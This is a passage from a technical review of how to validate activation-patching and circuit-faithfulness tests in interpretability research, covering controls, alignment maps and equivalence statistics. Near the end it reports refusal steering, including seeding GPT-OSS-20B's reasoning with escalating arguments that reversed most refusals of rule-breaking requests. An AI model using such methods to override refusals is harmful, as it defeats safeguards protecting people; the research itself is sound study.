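Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. A faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit, so the components inside it receive inputs they would not get in an ordinary run. One circuit may score higher than another only because these inputs disrupt it less.

To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the automated searches, half from InterpBench and half from the other tasks. The average loss of agreement was 3.4 points, and all 100 pairs were misranked on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. The researchers then undid part of the replacement without changing the circuits. They chose components at random and restored the signals that those components receive from outside the circuit when the intact model runs on the same input. For each pair,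 they tried ten random choices at each of five sizes, and counted a success if the same choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

| Share of components given their signals back | Rankings corrected (of 100) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92 |
| 40% | 87 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 5% | 60 |
| Any of these | 96 |

The 5% result is the most informative, because with 80% of the signals restored, both circuits are nearly the intact model and comparing them reveals little about either. At 5%, a successful choice typically restored the inputs of a single component, through 17 connections. So a small change in what a circuit receives can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

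This supports context distortion as a contributing cause, but the figure of 96 out of 100 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and most of the selected circuits were close in quality, so almost any disturbance might have reversed some of the rankings. Confirming the result on new prompts rules out a fluke of particular prompts but not this possibility. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it makes them wrong, and so how easily rankings flip in general. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

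### A perfect score without the published heads

Researchers often use the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as an answer key, although it is not known to be correct in the way that a compiled program is. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used it to compare six search methods in their software library, CircuitKIT. They measured ablation faithfulness, which is normalised recovery when everything outside the circuit is replaced with zeros. They also counted how many of the published circuit's 15 main attention heads were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

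| Method | Ablation faithfulness | Published heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 1.000 | 0 |
| EAP | 0.883 | 9 |
| IBCircuit | 0.709 | 5 |
| EAP-IG | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.039 | 2 |

CD-T, which traces how much each component contributes to the output, got a perfect score but found none of the published heads. EAP-GP, another gradient method, found the most heads but had one of the lowest scores. CD-T's circuit may be wrong in a way the test did not detect, GPT-2 may have a second valid circuit for the task, or the score and the number of published heads found may measure different things.

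The last explanation has the most support. The overlap column covers only the top 15 components, but the faithfulness column is for a much larger circuit. In another experiment at the same setting, on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. If the GPT-2 circuits kept the same share, CD-T's contained about 109 of the model's 156 components. Many or even all of the published heads could then be in the circuit but ranked below fifteenth.

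An overlap of zero is also less surprising than it looks. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and the list of 15 published heads contains no MLPs. That leaves three attention heads. If we picked three of the model's 144 heads at random, the probability of missing all 15 published ones would be

(129/144) × (128/143) × (127/142) = 0.72.

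We would need further experiments to establish either of the other explanations. If GPT-2 has a second valid circuit, CD-T's circuit should still work with the published heads removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that different subsets of a model can each preserve its performance, so this is a realistic possibility. If CD-T's circuit is wrong, it should fail in ways that an average logit difference hides, for example by not reproducing the model's errors. A simpler check would be to run CD-T on an InterpBench model, where the correct components are known.

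Two results give some reason to distrust the zero-replacement score in particular. On the same task, the circuit from EAP-IG did only 2.1 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. In a different experiment, Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The circuit recovered 0.85 of the gap between harmful and harmless requests when everything outside it was moved towards its values on a harmless request. With zeros instead, recovery was −2.61, meaning the model leaned further towards complying than the intact model does on a harmless request. A score that changes this much with the replacement is weak evidence for any circuit, including one that scores 1.000. CD-T's result also comes from a single random seed.

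### Swapping a state and computing what should follow

When a task's states can be computed, a researcher can test a single patch against an exact answer. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to repeat a quantity. The network reads a number of items and then a trigger token, and has to produce the same number of responses followed by an end token.

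One hypothesis is that the network keeps a single count, which goes up with every item and down with every response. Suppose the base sequence is one item, the trigger and one response. The count is back at 0, so the network should end the sequence. If the source sequence is three items, the count there is 3. Swapping only this count into the base run should make it produce three more responses and then end. The source run cannot serve as the reference for this swap, because it has not reached the trigger. Grant and colleagues therefore took the expected continuation from a program, and counted a swap as successful only if every response and the end token were correct.

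They located the count with distributed alignment search, the method that learns which directions to patch. A second hypothesis was that the network has two counters, one for items and one for responses, and stops when they are equal. These are the IIA values for GRUs, a type of network that passes one hidden state from token to token, on a version of the task with three kinds of item:

| Variable | Rotation only | Any invertible linear map |
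|---|---|---|
| Single count | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| Item counter | 0.481 | 0.917 |
| Response counter | 0.417 | 0.922 |

The single count did far better than the two counters when the search could only rotate the activations, but both hypotheses scored above 0.9 when it could also stretch and skew them. Grant and colleagues suggest this may happen because the single count is the difference between the two counters. A high score from the more flexible search therefore doesn't show which of these two programs the network follows, even though the reference is exact. That search still doesn't fit every program, since a third reached only 72% on this version of the task.

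Lucky matches can also occur when the reference is exact. One of the variables that Grant and colleagues swapped was the phase, which records whether the network is still reading items or already responding. If both sequences are in the same phase, the swap should change nothing, so a patch that does nothing passes. Grant and colleagues do not describe removing such pairs, and two of their four example pairs for the phase have matching phases. Since they sampled positions uniformly and each sequence has as many responses as items, about half of all pairs should share a phase. Correcting the GRUs' IIA for phase with the formula given earlier lowers it from 0.937 to about 0.87. On a version of the task where items and responses use the same token, the rotation-only IIA was 0.373, which is below the expected score of a patch that does nothing.

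Transformers gave a different result. Grant and colleagues replaced a two-layer transformer's entire hidden state at one token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. In 96.4% of cases the network behaved as it would have without the swap. This score measures agreement with the base run, so a high value here means that the swap transferred almost nothing. Grant and colleagues conclude that these transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step instead of carrying it forward.

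### Removing the pairs that already match

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, excluded pairs on which a patch could succeed by doing nothing. They trained looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to simulate a small machine. The prompt contains a table that gives the machine's output and next state for each combination of state and input symbol. The model then reads 32 symbols and has to give the state and output after each one. A separate program computes the correct answers.

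In these models, the answer for the nth symbol appears after the nth loop. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols, which left the machine in different states. After loop 8, they copied the model's whole hidden vector at the eighth symbol from the source run into the base run. If this vector holds the machine's state, the base run should continue from the source's state through the remaining 24 symbols.

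Two different states can lead to the same answers, so Zhou and colleagues computed both continuations for each pair and kept only the pairs whose continuations differed. This left 237 of 256 pairs. In each of ten separately trained models, all 237 swaps produced the correct state and output at every one of the 24 remaining symbols. Copying a vector back into its own run changed nothing. Matching 48 predictions in a row by luck is extremely unlikely, so this is strong evidence that the vector is enough to determine the rest of the computation. They do not claim that the vector holds only the state, or that the model encodes the state in a unique way.

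The result also depended on when the researchers read the answers. Early answers fade in these models as the loops continue, with or without a swap, so they read each answer at the loop where it first appears. If they had read all 32 answers after the last loop, even the intact model would have failed on every example, and a successful swap would have looked like a failure.

### A right answer from a state that no longer works

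Zhou and colleagues also found that a hidden vector can give the right answer and still be unfit for later steps. They held each symbol's vector fixed from the loop where its answer first appears, as happens in models that stop updating a token once its answer seems settled.

Every frozen vector came from the model's own run on the same input. In twelve of the models, all 32 answers were correct at the moment of freezing, and these answers stayed correct if the researchers stored them outside the model and let the vectors keep changing. When the researchers froze the vectors instead, at most 2% of examples were fully correct. The first two symbols kept their correct answers, but accuracy on the third fell to 68% in one group of models, and later symbols had more errors. The third symbol's answer depends on an update that the first symbol's vector receives after the first symbol's answer has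 appeared.

In another group of models, which keep their answers well, freezing lowered accuracy on the last symbol from 100% to 4.1%. Waiting two more loops before freezing restored it to 99.8%. Delaying the freeze also helped a network that solves mazes. It solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel stopped changing as soon as its answer was settled, 28 with a delay of two steps, and all 32 with a delay of four.

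In a patching experiment, the choice of outputs to compare therefore matters as much as the choice of reference run. A researcher who checked only the first symbol's answer would conclude that the frozen model is equivalent to the intact one, but the two models differ on the answers that depend on that symbol.

### What a pass is worth

Models with known mechanisms make it possible to calibrate an agreement test, in the same way that doctors calibrate a medical test on patients whose condition they already know. Suppose that 95% of right patches pass the test, that 30% of wrong ones pass too, and that half of all candidates are right. These numbers are invented. Among 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

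| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 right patches | 475 | 25 |
| 500 wrong patches | 150 | 350 |

Of the 625 patches that pass, 475 (76%) are right. A failure is more informative, since 350 of the 375 patches that fail (93%) are wrong.

The 76% depends heavily on what proportion of the candidates were right to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are right, 95 right patches and 270 wrong ones pass, so only 26% of the patches that pass are right. An automated search, which tries many candidates and keeps those that score well, is closer to this case. If ten wrong patches each have an independent 30% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

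A second test helps if its errors differ from those of the first. With two independent tests of this quality and half of the candidates right, a patch that passed both would be right 91% of the time. But several scores computed from the same runs are far from independent. In the experiment with edited circuits, Geng and colleagues also ranked the pairs by logit difference and by difference in probability. On the four tasks with published circuits, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 cases, which is 22% of the cases that KL divergence ranked incorrectly. If the errors had been independent and the other two scores had about the same 18% error rate as KL divergence, that share would have been about 3%.

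The 30% in the example also hides a choice about which wrong patches to include. Geng and colleagues' edits to the published circuit for indirect object identification illustrate this:

| Share of connections exchanged | Average agreement with the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| One connection of 963 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 66.2% |
| 75% | 47.7% |

A 90% agreement threshold will accept most circuits with a single wrong connection and reject most circuits in which 20% of the connections are wrong. A false-acceptance rate therefore means little without a description of the wrong circuits tested. Correct circuits don't always score perfectly, since some of the known InterpBench circuits failed to reproduce 2% to 3% of their models' answers.

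No published study appears to measure these rates for the most common kind of patching experiment. Such a study would have to score each patch in a model with a known mechanism both by agreement with the source run and by whether the patched model is in the right state. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* compared the same patches with both the source run's answer and a computed answer, but in an ordinary model whose mechanism is unknown. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the source and base runs share all the symbols after the swap, so the source run's continuation and the computed one are the same by design. Researchers could give the two runs different later symbols so that these continuations differ, then patch in a mixture of right and wrong vectors and count how many of the wrong ones still match the source run.

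## Control experiments in which agreement ought to fail

A researcher can count how many wrong patches pass an agreement test even when she doesn't know the model's mechanism and so can't count how many right ones pass. Wrong patches are easy to make. She can patch the wrong place, copy from an unrelated source, or apply her whole method to a model that never learned the task. If these patches match the reference almost as often as the real one does, a match is weak evidence that the real patch is right.

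### Random rotations and untrained models

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used two such controls when applying distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The hypothesis was that Alpaca follows an algorithm that checks the price against each bound separately and then combines the two results. The search learned a rotation of the activations meant to place those two results in certain coordinates. When those coordinates were swapped between prompts at one layer and token, Alpaca's answer matched the algorithm's 83% of the time.

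With a random rotation in place of the learned one, IIA fell to 53%. Correcting 0.83 for chance agreement, with 53% as the baseline, gives 0.64. The baseline also depends on the hypothesis. For two hypotheses that the researchers rejected, random rotations scored about 60%, so their best scores of 70% and 72% are weaker than they look.

A random rotation can't show how much of the score comes from the search, which adjusts 16.8 million numbers to make the swaps succeed. The researchers therefore ran the same search on a LLaMA-7B model with random weights, which got almost every question wrong. The fitted alignments scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The search had found directions that push the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. It could also find directions that made the model say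 "dog" or "give".

These alignments dropped to 0% on all of the study's robustness checks, which changed the price bounds, added irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also dropped to 0% when moved to another untrained model with different random weights. Alpaca's best score fell only from 86% to 83% with irrelevant text or the new answer words. The robustness checks therefore separated the two models more clearly than the original test, where the untrained model's best score was within 17 points of Alpaca's.

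### Alignment maps that can fit almost anything

A rotation can only describe the activations along new straight axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the search can use more flexible functions. An alignment map φ converts activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these and converts the result back:

patched activation = φ⁻¹( φ(base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(source) ).

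Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment between the network and the algorithm always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
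- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If the activations determine the input, φ can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and store its value in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

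The fifth assumption requires the network and the algorithm to already agree on ordinary inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to algorithms for tasks the network cannot do. It shows that with unrestricted maps, swaps cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. In the earlier example, swapping an intermediate sum distinguished (a + b) + c from a + (b + c), but only because we knew in advance which number in each network was the sum.

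The theorem also doesn't establish whether a researcher could find such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification with Pythia, a family of language models. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They used a neural network that can run in both directions as φ. This map reached an IIA of 100% on held-out examples in models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters.

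The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, so it fails the untrained-model control. A linear map passes the control because its IIA came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

However, the maps that researchers can train do not fit every hypothesis. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, flexible maps reached more than 80% IIA before the network was trained, for the hypothesis that it checks each pair separately. For the hypothesis that the network first copies one of the vectors and then computes the answer in a single step, IIA stayed around 50% even with a flexible map and a trained network. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map. The untrained-model control therefore has to use the same kind of map and the same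 hypothesis as the real experiment.

Restricting the search to linear maps only partly solves the problem. It assumes that the model stores information linearly, and there is evidence that models store some information in other ways. A linear search would miss that information, but a flexible search might itself create the agreement being tested for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two.

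Model stitching has a similar problem. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs well, she may conclude that the two networks represent information in similar ways. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) examines this method.

Stitching results need caution because the connecting layer can learn to produce the right outputs by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that training this layer on correct labels, or on the second network's outputs, can be "overly forgiving". Training it to match activations at the join can be too strict, because this also penalises differences that the later layers ignore. The paper proposes matching activations in all the layers between the join and the layer before the output.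 *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the connecting layer learns by itself. This is the stitching version of the untrained-model control.

### A match through a dormant pathway

Even a linear patch can match the reference perfectly for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda made this argument in 2023 with a tiny network, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, work through in detail. The network copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, with H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and

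output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3.

H1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H2 would affect the output, but it is always zero, so the pathway through it is dormant. The input therefore affects the output only through H3.

Suppose the researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights H1 and H2 equally, using a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The base has the value 1/√2 along this direction, and the source has 5/√2. The patch therefore moves the activations by 4/√2 along the direction, which adds 2 to H1 and 2 to H2.

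| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched output equals the source output, although H3 still has its base value. H1 supplied the information about the source, and the patch moved part of it into H2, where it could affect the output. This happens for every pair of inputs, so neither a larger test set nor scoring each example separately would reveal the problem. A researcher who concluded that the network normally carries its input through H1 and H2 would be wrong.

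### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions and reported them in real language models. Wu and colleagues disputed both the evidence and the name.

Their first objection is to the metric. In one experiment, Makelov and co-authors looked for a direction in GPT-2's MLP layers that held the order of the names in indirect object identification. The metric was the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction below 100% leaves the right name ahead on average. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 is a reduction of about 50%, but the answer stays the same. One patch in the experiment had a reduction of 46.7% and an IIA of only 4.2%.

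No patch in the MLP layers had an IIA above 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an IIA of 4% in the MLP layers and 70% in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure in the MLP layers, so it produced no convincing explanation that could be an illusion.

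A second experiment, on factual recall, fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. They would expect it to fail on other facts.

Their most general objection is to the test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer's output and a part that doesn't. If patching the first part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. But activations normally vary in ways that don't affect the next layer's output, so directions that the model really uses can also fail the test.

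In the tiny network, for example, patching H3 alone is clearly right and changes the output from 1 to 5. The test splits H3's direction, (0, 0, 1), into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the effective part gives only 1.8, so the test would reject H3. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction through the dormant unit, so the right direction does worse than the one the test was designed to reject.

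Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code rescales the effective part to length 1, and they expect this to make the result for H3 worse. In this network, rescaling instead improves the result, because the output becomes 5 for both directions and the test rejects neither. With or without rescaling, the test fails to distinguish the right direction from the wrong one.

The reply is therefore convincing about the test and about the experiments in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also argue that these directions reveal how the network works, because patching them changes the output. This is good evidence that a direction can control the output, but it isn't evidence that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs. The tiny network doesn't, because H2 is always zero on those inputs. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it answers.

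### Patched states that ordinary inputs never produce

In the tiny network, a researcher could have noticed the problem by looking at H2, which is 2 in the patched run and 0 on every ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often patches create such states and when they matter.

Even simple patches can produce activations outside the model's ordinary range. Suppose a model's ordinary activations on two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Unless the ordinary activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, some swap will produce a state outside them. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods moved activations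 away from their usual distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

Such a departure is often harmless. If later layers ignore the difference, or use only a value's sign and the sign hasn't changed, it doesn't affect the rest of the computation. It does matter in another constructed example. A network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Ordinary A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, but never unit 3. The researcher takes two B inputs and adds the average difference between the classes to each. The network now assigns both to class A, so agreement with the intended class is 100%. But only one of them activates unit 1, as an ordinary A input might, while the other activates only unit 3.

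A hidden change of this kind can also affect the output in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.5, the network still assigns the patched state with unit 3 active to A, so a test that used only this context would not detect the change. When the number is 0.9, the network assigns the patched state to C, although it would not assign any ordinary A or B input to C in that context.

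One proposed safeguard moves the patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations. This removes the change that relied on unit 3, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from an unnatural state. But it also removes the change that went through unit 1, because both patched states move to the midpoint of two ordinary A activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to A. Failing this check therefore does not prove that a patch used an abnormal pathway.

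Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during the search by adding a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended variable values. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In a test with simulated activations, the standard search and one that used only the penalty had almost the same IIA (0.997 and 0.999), but the patched states' distance from the ordinary distribution was 0.032 with the standard search and 0.007 with the penalty alone.

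Unlike IIA, that distance indicated how well the alignments would work on classes outside the training set. Alignments whose patched states were closer to the ordinary distribution did better, and distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes. The simulated activations had only two meaningful dimensions, so the relationship may be weaker in language models. Grant and colleagues also stress that a small distance does not rule out a hidden pathway.

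### Controls for a single patching experiment

Most patching experiments need simpler controls, each aimed at a particular mistake.

| Control | Result if the patch works as claimed | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-swap: copy a run's activations back into the same run | No change | Faults in the patching code |
| Random position or direction | Few matches | Any disturbance of that size produces the answer |
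| Shuffled source: copy from an unrelated example | Few answers that repeat the source | The model repeats whatever the patch contains |
| Unused source: change a fact that the task does not need | No change | The patch pushes towards an answer regardless of the fact's role |
| Rearranged facts: keep the names but change what is true of them | The answer follows the new facts | The patch encodes a memorised answer |
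| Graded positive control: make changes known to work, at several strengths | More matches as strength increases | The test is too weak to detect a real effect |

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, ran what amounts to a self-swap on Qwen3.5-27B. They rebuilt the model's stored state from pieces of the same run, and the output matched the ordinary output in all 3,072 comparisons. The match is good evidence that their code works, but a self-swap would also succeed if they had chosen the wrong layer or tokens.

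Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, combined several controls. Their prompts list made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each step. The researchers patched the tokens where the model states one step, using a run in which that step has a different result. The remaining facts then determine a new final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

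| Patch | Share giving the answer tested for |
|---|---|
| Stated step, at the main layer | 76.9% |
| Same activations at a random position | 8.9–12.5% |
| Source from an unrelated example | 1–15% |
| After the model has given its answer | 0% |
| The underlying fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |

For the unrelated source, the "answer tested for" is the source's own made-up name, which does not appear in the base prompt. This control matters most for the last step of a chain, where the predicted answer is the name the patch brings in. At that step, a model that repeated the name without using it in any lookup would appear to confirm the hypothesis.

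In the positive control, changing the fact itself gives the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so 76.9% is about 93% of the rate we could expect (the paper's own figure is 96%). If a right patch gives the predicted answer 83% of the time and a random-position patch does so 11.3% of the time (the paper's overall figure), then one match multiplies the odds in favour of the right patch by about 7. The controls don't cover every explanation. In early layers, patching a name's activations is nearly the same as replacing the name in the text, so the researchers base their main claim on a middle layer.

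Sun and Kazakov tested whether a patch changes a fact or just pushes the model towards an answer. Their prompts list the permissions of two user profiles, identify the active profile, and end with a question about whether it may use a particular service. The patch replaces the activations for one profile's permissions. It should change the answer if that profile is active and have no effect if the other one is, because the answer then doesn't depend on the patched permissions.

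| Layer of the patch (of 64) | Answers changed, patched profile active | Answers changed, other profile active |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| 31 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| 47 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The effect of the patch at layer 15 depends on which profile the task uses, so a general push towards "yes" or "no" cannot explain it. The patches at layers 31 and 47 pass the unused-source control only because they have little or no effect. The layer-15 result comes from a planned secondary comparison. The main test was at layer 31, where the patch raised the number of answers matching the source from 1 to 8 out of 512 and failed the criterion set in advance.

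The same study shows why rearranging the facts is useful. Sun and Kazakov trained vectors to add to the model's activations so that it would choose the service that would be right under a different condition, such as another profile. On the menus used for training, one version raised the number of correct choices from 35 to 119 out of 128. When they kept the services' identifiers but rearranged their costs and requirements, correct choices fell from 37 without the vector to 30 with it. The model also chose the identifier from training 33 times instead of 6, which indicates that the vectors mostly encoded which identifiers to choose. Stating the new condition in the prompt gave 65 correct choices on the same rearranged menus, so the model could use the condition at least some of the time.

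Comparison with random directions can overturn a positive result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along a "harmfulness" direction switched 23% of replies between compliance and refusal. A later test on 100 requests compared this direction with 20 random ones of the same length. The harmfulness direction switched no replies, while random directions switched many that had been close to the boundary between compliance and refusal. The number of switched replies was therefore not a good measure of whether the model uses the direction.

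Reblitz-Richardson also used a positive control when measuring how far various directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lie within a set of directions related to moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, directions known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Because the known moral directions scored low, a low score there could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality. This measure concerns the geometry of activations, not agreement between outputs, but a patching test can fail in the same way.

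In a patching experiment on Llama, the effect on refusal varied erratically because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests before the patch, which left little room for refusals to increase. The same patch had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgement, so the erratic refusal results did not mean that the patching was faulty.

Testing an intervention at several strengths can show whether a null result comes from a weak intervention. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, refused requests that broke its rules. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with text that argued for allowing the request, and none of seven refusals changed. In a later series with increasingly strong arguments, the strongest changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten when the test was repeated on the same requests. These samples are small and the interventions changed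 text instead of activations, but the series showed that the refusals could be reversed.

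## Statistical tests of equivalence and the choice of threshold

Every agreement score comes from a limited sample of prompts. To call two runs equivalent, a researcher therefore has to decide how large a difference to tolerate and show that the sample rules out a larger one.

### Testing for equivalence instead of difference

Finding no statistically significant difference between two runs does not show that they are equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, describes this inference as a common mistake. In a significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. A small or noisy sample rarely does, so the less data she collects, the more likely she is to conclude wrongly that the runs are equivalent.

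The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter to her. She then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and tries to reject both versions of this assumption: that the difference is −δ or lower, and that it is +δ or higher. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she can claim equivalence within the margin. In a large sample, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval,

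mean difference ± 1.645 × standard error,

lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose the measure is the logit difference, the margin is 0.5, and three patches give these invented results:

| Patch | Mean difference from reference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent within ±0.5? |
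|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.35 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.56 to 0.76 | No | Not shown |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Yes | Yes |

A and B have the same mean difference from the reference, and neither difference is significant. But B's interval crosses the margin, so B could still plausibly differ from the reference by an amount that matters. C differs detectably from the reference, but by less than the researcher cares about.

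If the true mean difference is 0.5 or more, a patch will pass this test at most 5% of the time. But a wrong patch that reproduces the reference's outputs will nearly always pass, so the 5% is not the rate at which the test accepts wrong patches. Researchers could measure that rate on models with known mechanisms. Positive and negative differences can also cancel in the mean. To rule this out, the researcher has to apply the test to the absolute gap or to KL divergence, where only the upper end of the interval matters.

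### A test with equivalence as its null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, includes a test that it calls an equivalence test, but the burden of proof is the other way round. Let Δ be the circuit's task score minus the intact model's score on the same input. The null hypothesis is

| P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < ε, with ε = 0.1.

In words, the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. A circuit passes unless the data refute this.

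With little data, almost any circuit passes the test. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, the most lopsided result possible on five prompts has a p-value of 0.088, so no circuit can fail at the 5% level. On ten prompts, a circuit that scores below the model eight times still passes. If the researcher instead had to show that the share of prompts on which the circuit scores below the model lies between 40% and 60%, even a circuit with a share of exactly 50% would need about 68 prompts to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test passes circuits it should reject.

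They ran two other tests. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model's scores are still related to the intact model's scores. The minimality test checks whether any connections in the circuit matter no more than randomly added ones.

| Circuit | Share of inputs where it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
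| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Disputed |

The docstring entry is "disputed" because the paper's main text reports a pass, while its appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal. The Tracr circuits passed the equivalence test by construction. The formula would have failed them, because a circuit that always ties with the model beats it 0% of the time, which is far from the 50% the formula treats as equivalence.

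The test uses only the sign of the circuit's error on each input, so it establishes neither mean-level nor per-example equivalence. A circuit whose logit difference is 5 too high on half of the inputs and 5 too low on the other half never matches the model. It would still pass, because its logit difference is higher than the model's exactly half of the time, which satisfies the null hypothesis. A circuit that is 0.01 too high on half of the inputs and 5 too low on the rest would also pass, with an average error of about −2.5. But a circuit that is 0.001 too low on every input would fail.

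None of the four circuits from trained models benefited from this loophole, since all of them usually scored below the model. But a circuit can be much better than chance without being equivalent to the model. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

### Certifying an average

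Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the score looks good. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes they fixed the sample size in advance. If a researcher tests for a difference ten times at evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy. The researcher first declares a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. Her claim is then about a single number,

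θ = average of Y(x, I), over inputs x drawn from D and interventions I drawn from Π.

If Y is 1 for a successful swap and 0 otherwise, θ is the IIA over all the declared swaps.

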